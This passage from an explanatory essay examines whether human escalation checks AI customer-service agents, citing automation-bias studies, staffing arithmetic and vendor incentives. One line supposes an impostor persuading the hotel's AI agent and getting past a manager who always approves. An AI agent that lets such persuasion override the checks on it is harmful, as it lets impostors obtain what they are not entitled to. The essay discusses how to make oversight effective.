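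A treatment missing from the list is an unregistered case, and a qualified human formally decided each of these claims. Elliott reports that Georgia will soon forbid health insurers to refuse care unless a human reviews and approves the refusal. Whether that helps patients will depend on how long the human spends on each review.

More time doesn't completely solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half got sound suggestions throughout, and their average accuracy was 84.9 per cent. The other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases, and their average accuracy was 73.3 per cent.

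All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone did not protect them. The sample is small, and the second group still got most of the diagnoses right. But the doctors had over twelve minutes for each case and nobody waiting, which are better conditions than a duty manager has at midnight with a guest in the lobby.

Experience seems to help more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 46 per cent.

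If the hotel's manager always follows the agent's recommendation, the manager makes the same mistakes as the agent. The $20 call then only adds delay, and an impostor who persuades the agent gets past the manager too. The hotel can't detect this from how often the two agree, because 98 per cent agreement could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that the manager never checks.

### Repairing the process

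Defenders of escalation can reply that these are failures of staffing and design. HMRC cut its staff too soon, PayPal's bot had a broken transfer, and Cigna's doctors worked in a system that let them approve refusals in bulk. On this view, companies can make escalation work by choosing carefully which cases to pass on, setting a deadline and giving reviewers real authority.

Bain recommends the first of these. A bot would handle simple, low-stakes requests and immediately transfer complex or high-stakes ones to a person with an AI assistant. Good evidence shows that such assistants let staff handle more cases. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and less experienced staff gained the most. Customers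 also asked for a manager less often. But the tool didn't decide cases for the agents, and the experiments with doctors suggest that recommendations carry more risk than drafts.

Sharing reviewers among many desks would also make it affordable to have someone awake. Suppose a chain's 200 desks escalate a total of ten cases an hour. With one reviewer who takes five minutes per case, the average guest waits 30 minutes for a decision. A second reviewer cuts that to about six minutes. At the earlier prices, the second reviewer costs the chain $4.80 per case and saves each guest about $38 worth of waiting. But the chain pays the whole cost, and most of the benefit goes to the guests. A legal deadline would give the chain a reason to pay if it applied at night and couldn't be met by offering an appointment the next day.

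Even two reviewers could not cope if a large booking website lost its connection and every desk called about it in the same hour. Someone has to group the calls so that the manager can make one decision for all guests with that website's confirmations. The agents would then escalate only the cases that differ.

Most of the evidence that giving a human real authority helps comes from outside customer service. In Andhra Pradesh, for example, village officers could override a failed fingerprint check, which seems to have reduced wrongful refusals. Those officers were local and could often judge the person in front of them. A remote manager would need another way to judge a case, such as access to the booking websites' own systems.

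Habitual approval is harder to fix, but one approach has worked in an experiment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by showing them its recommendation only after they have made their own decision. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when they got the recommendation together with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, so busy managers may press for something easier. A hotel could also occasionally send its managers a case about an invented guest, with a right answer it already knows, and count how many they get wrong.

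How companies pay for their software may undermine escalation. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That makes it cheaper for a hotel to escalate. But a vendor on those terms earns money only from conversations that no human finishes, so the hotel should decide for itself when the agent calls the manager.
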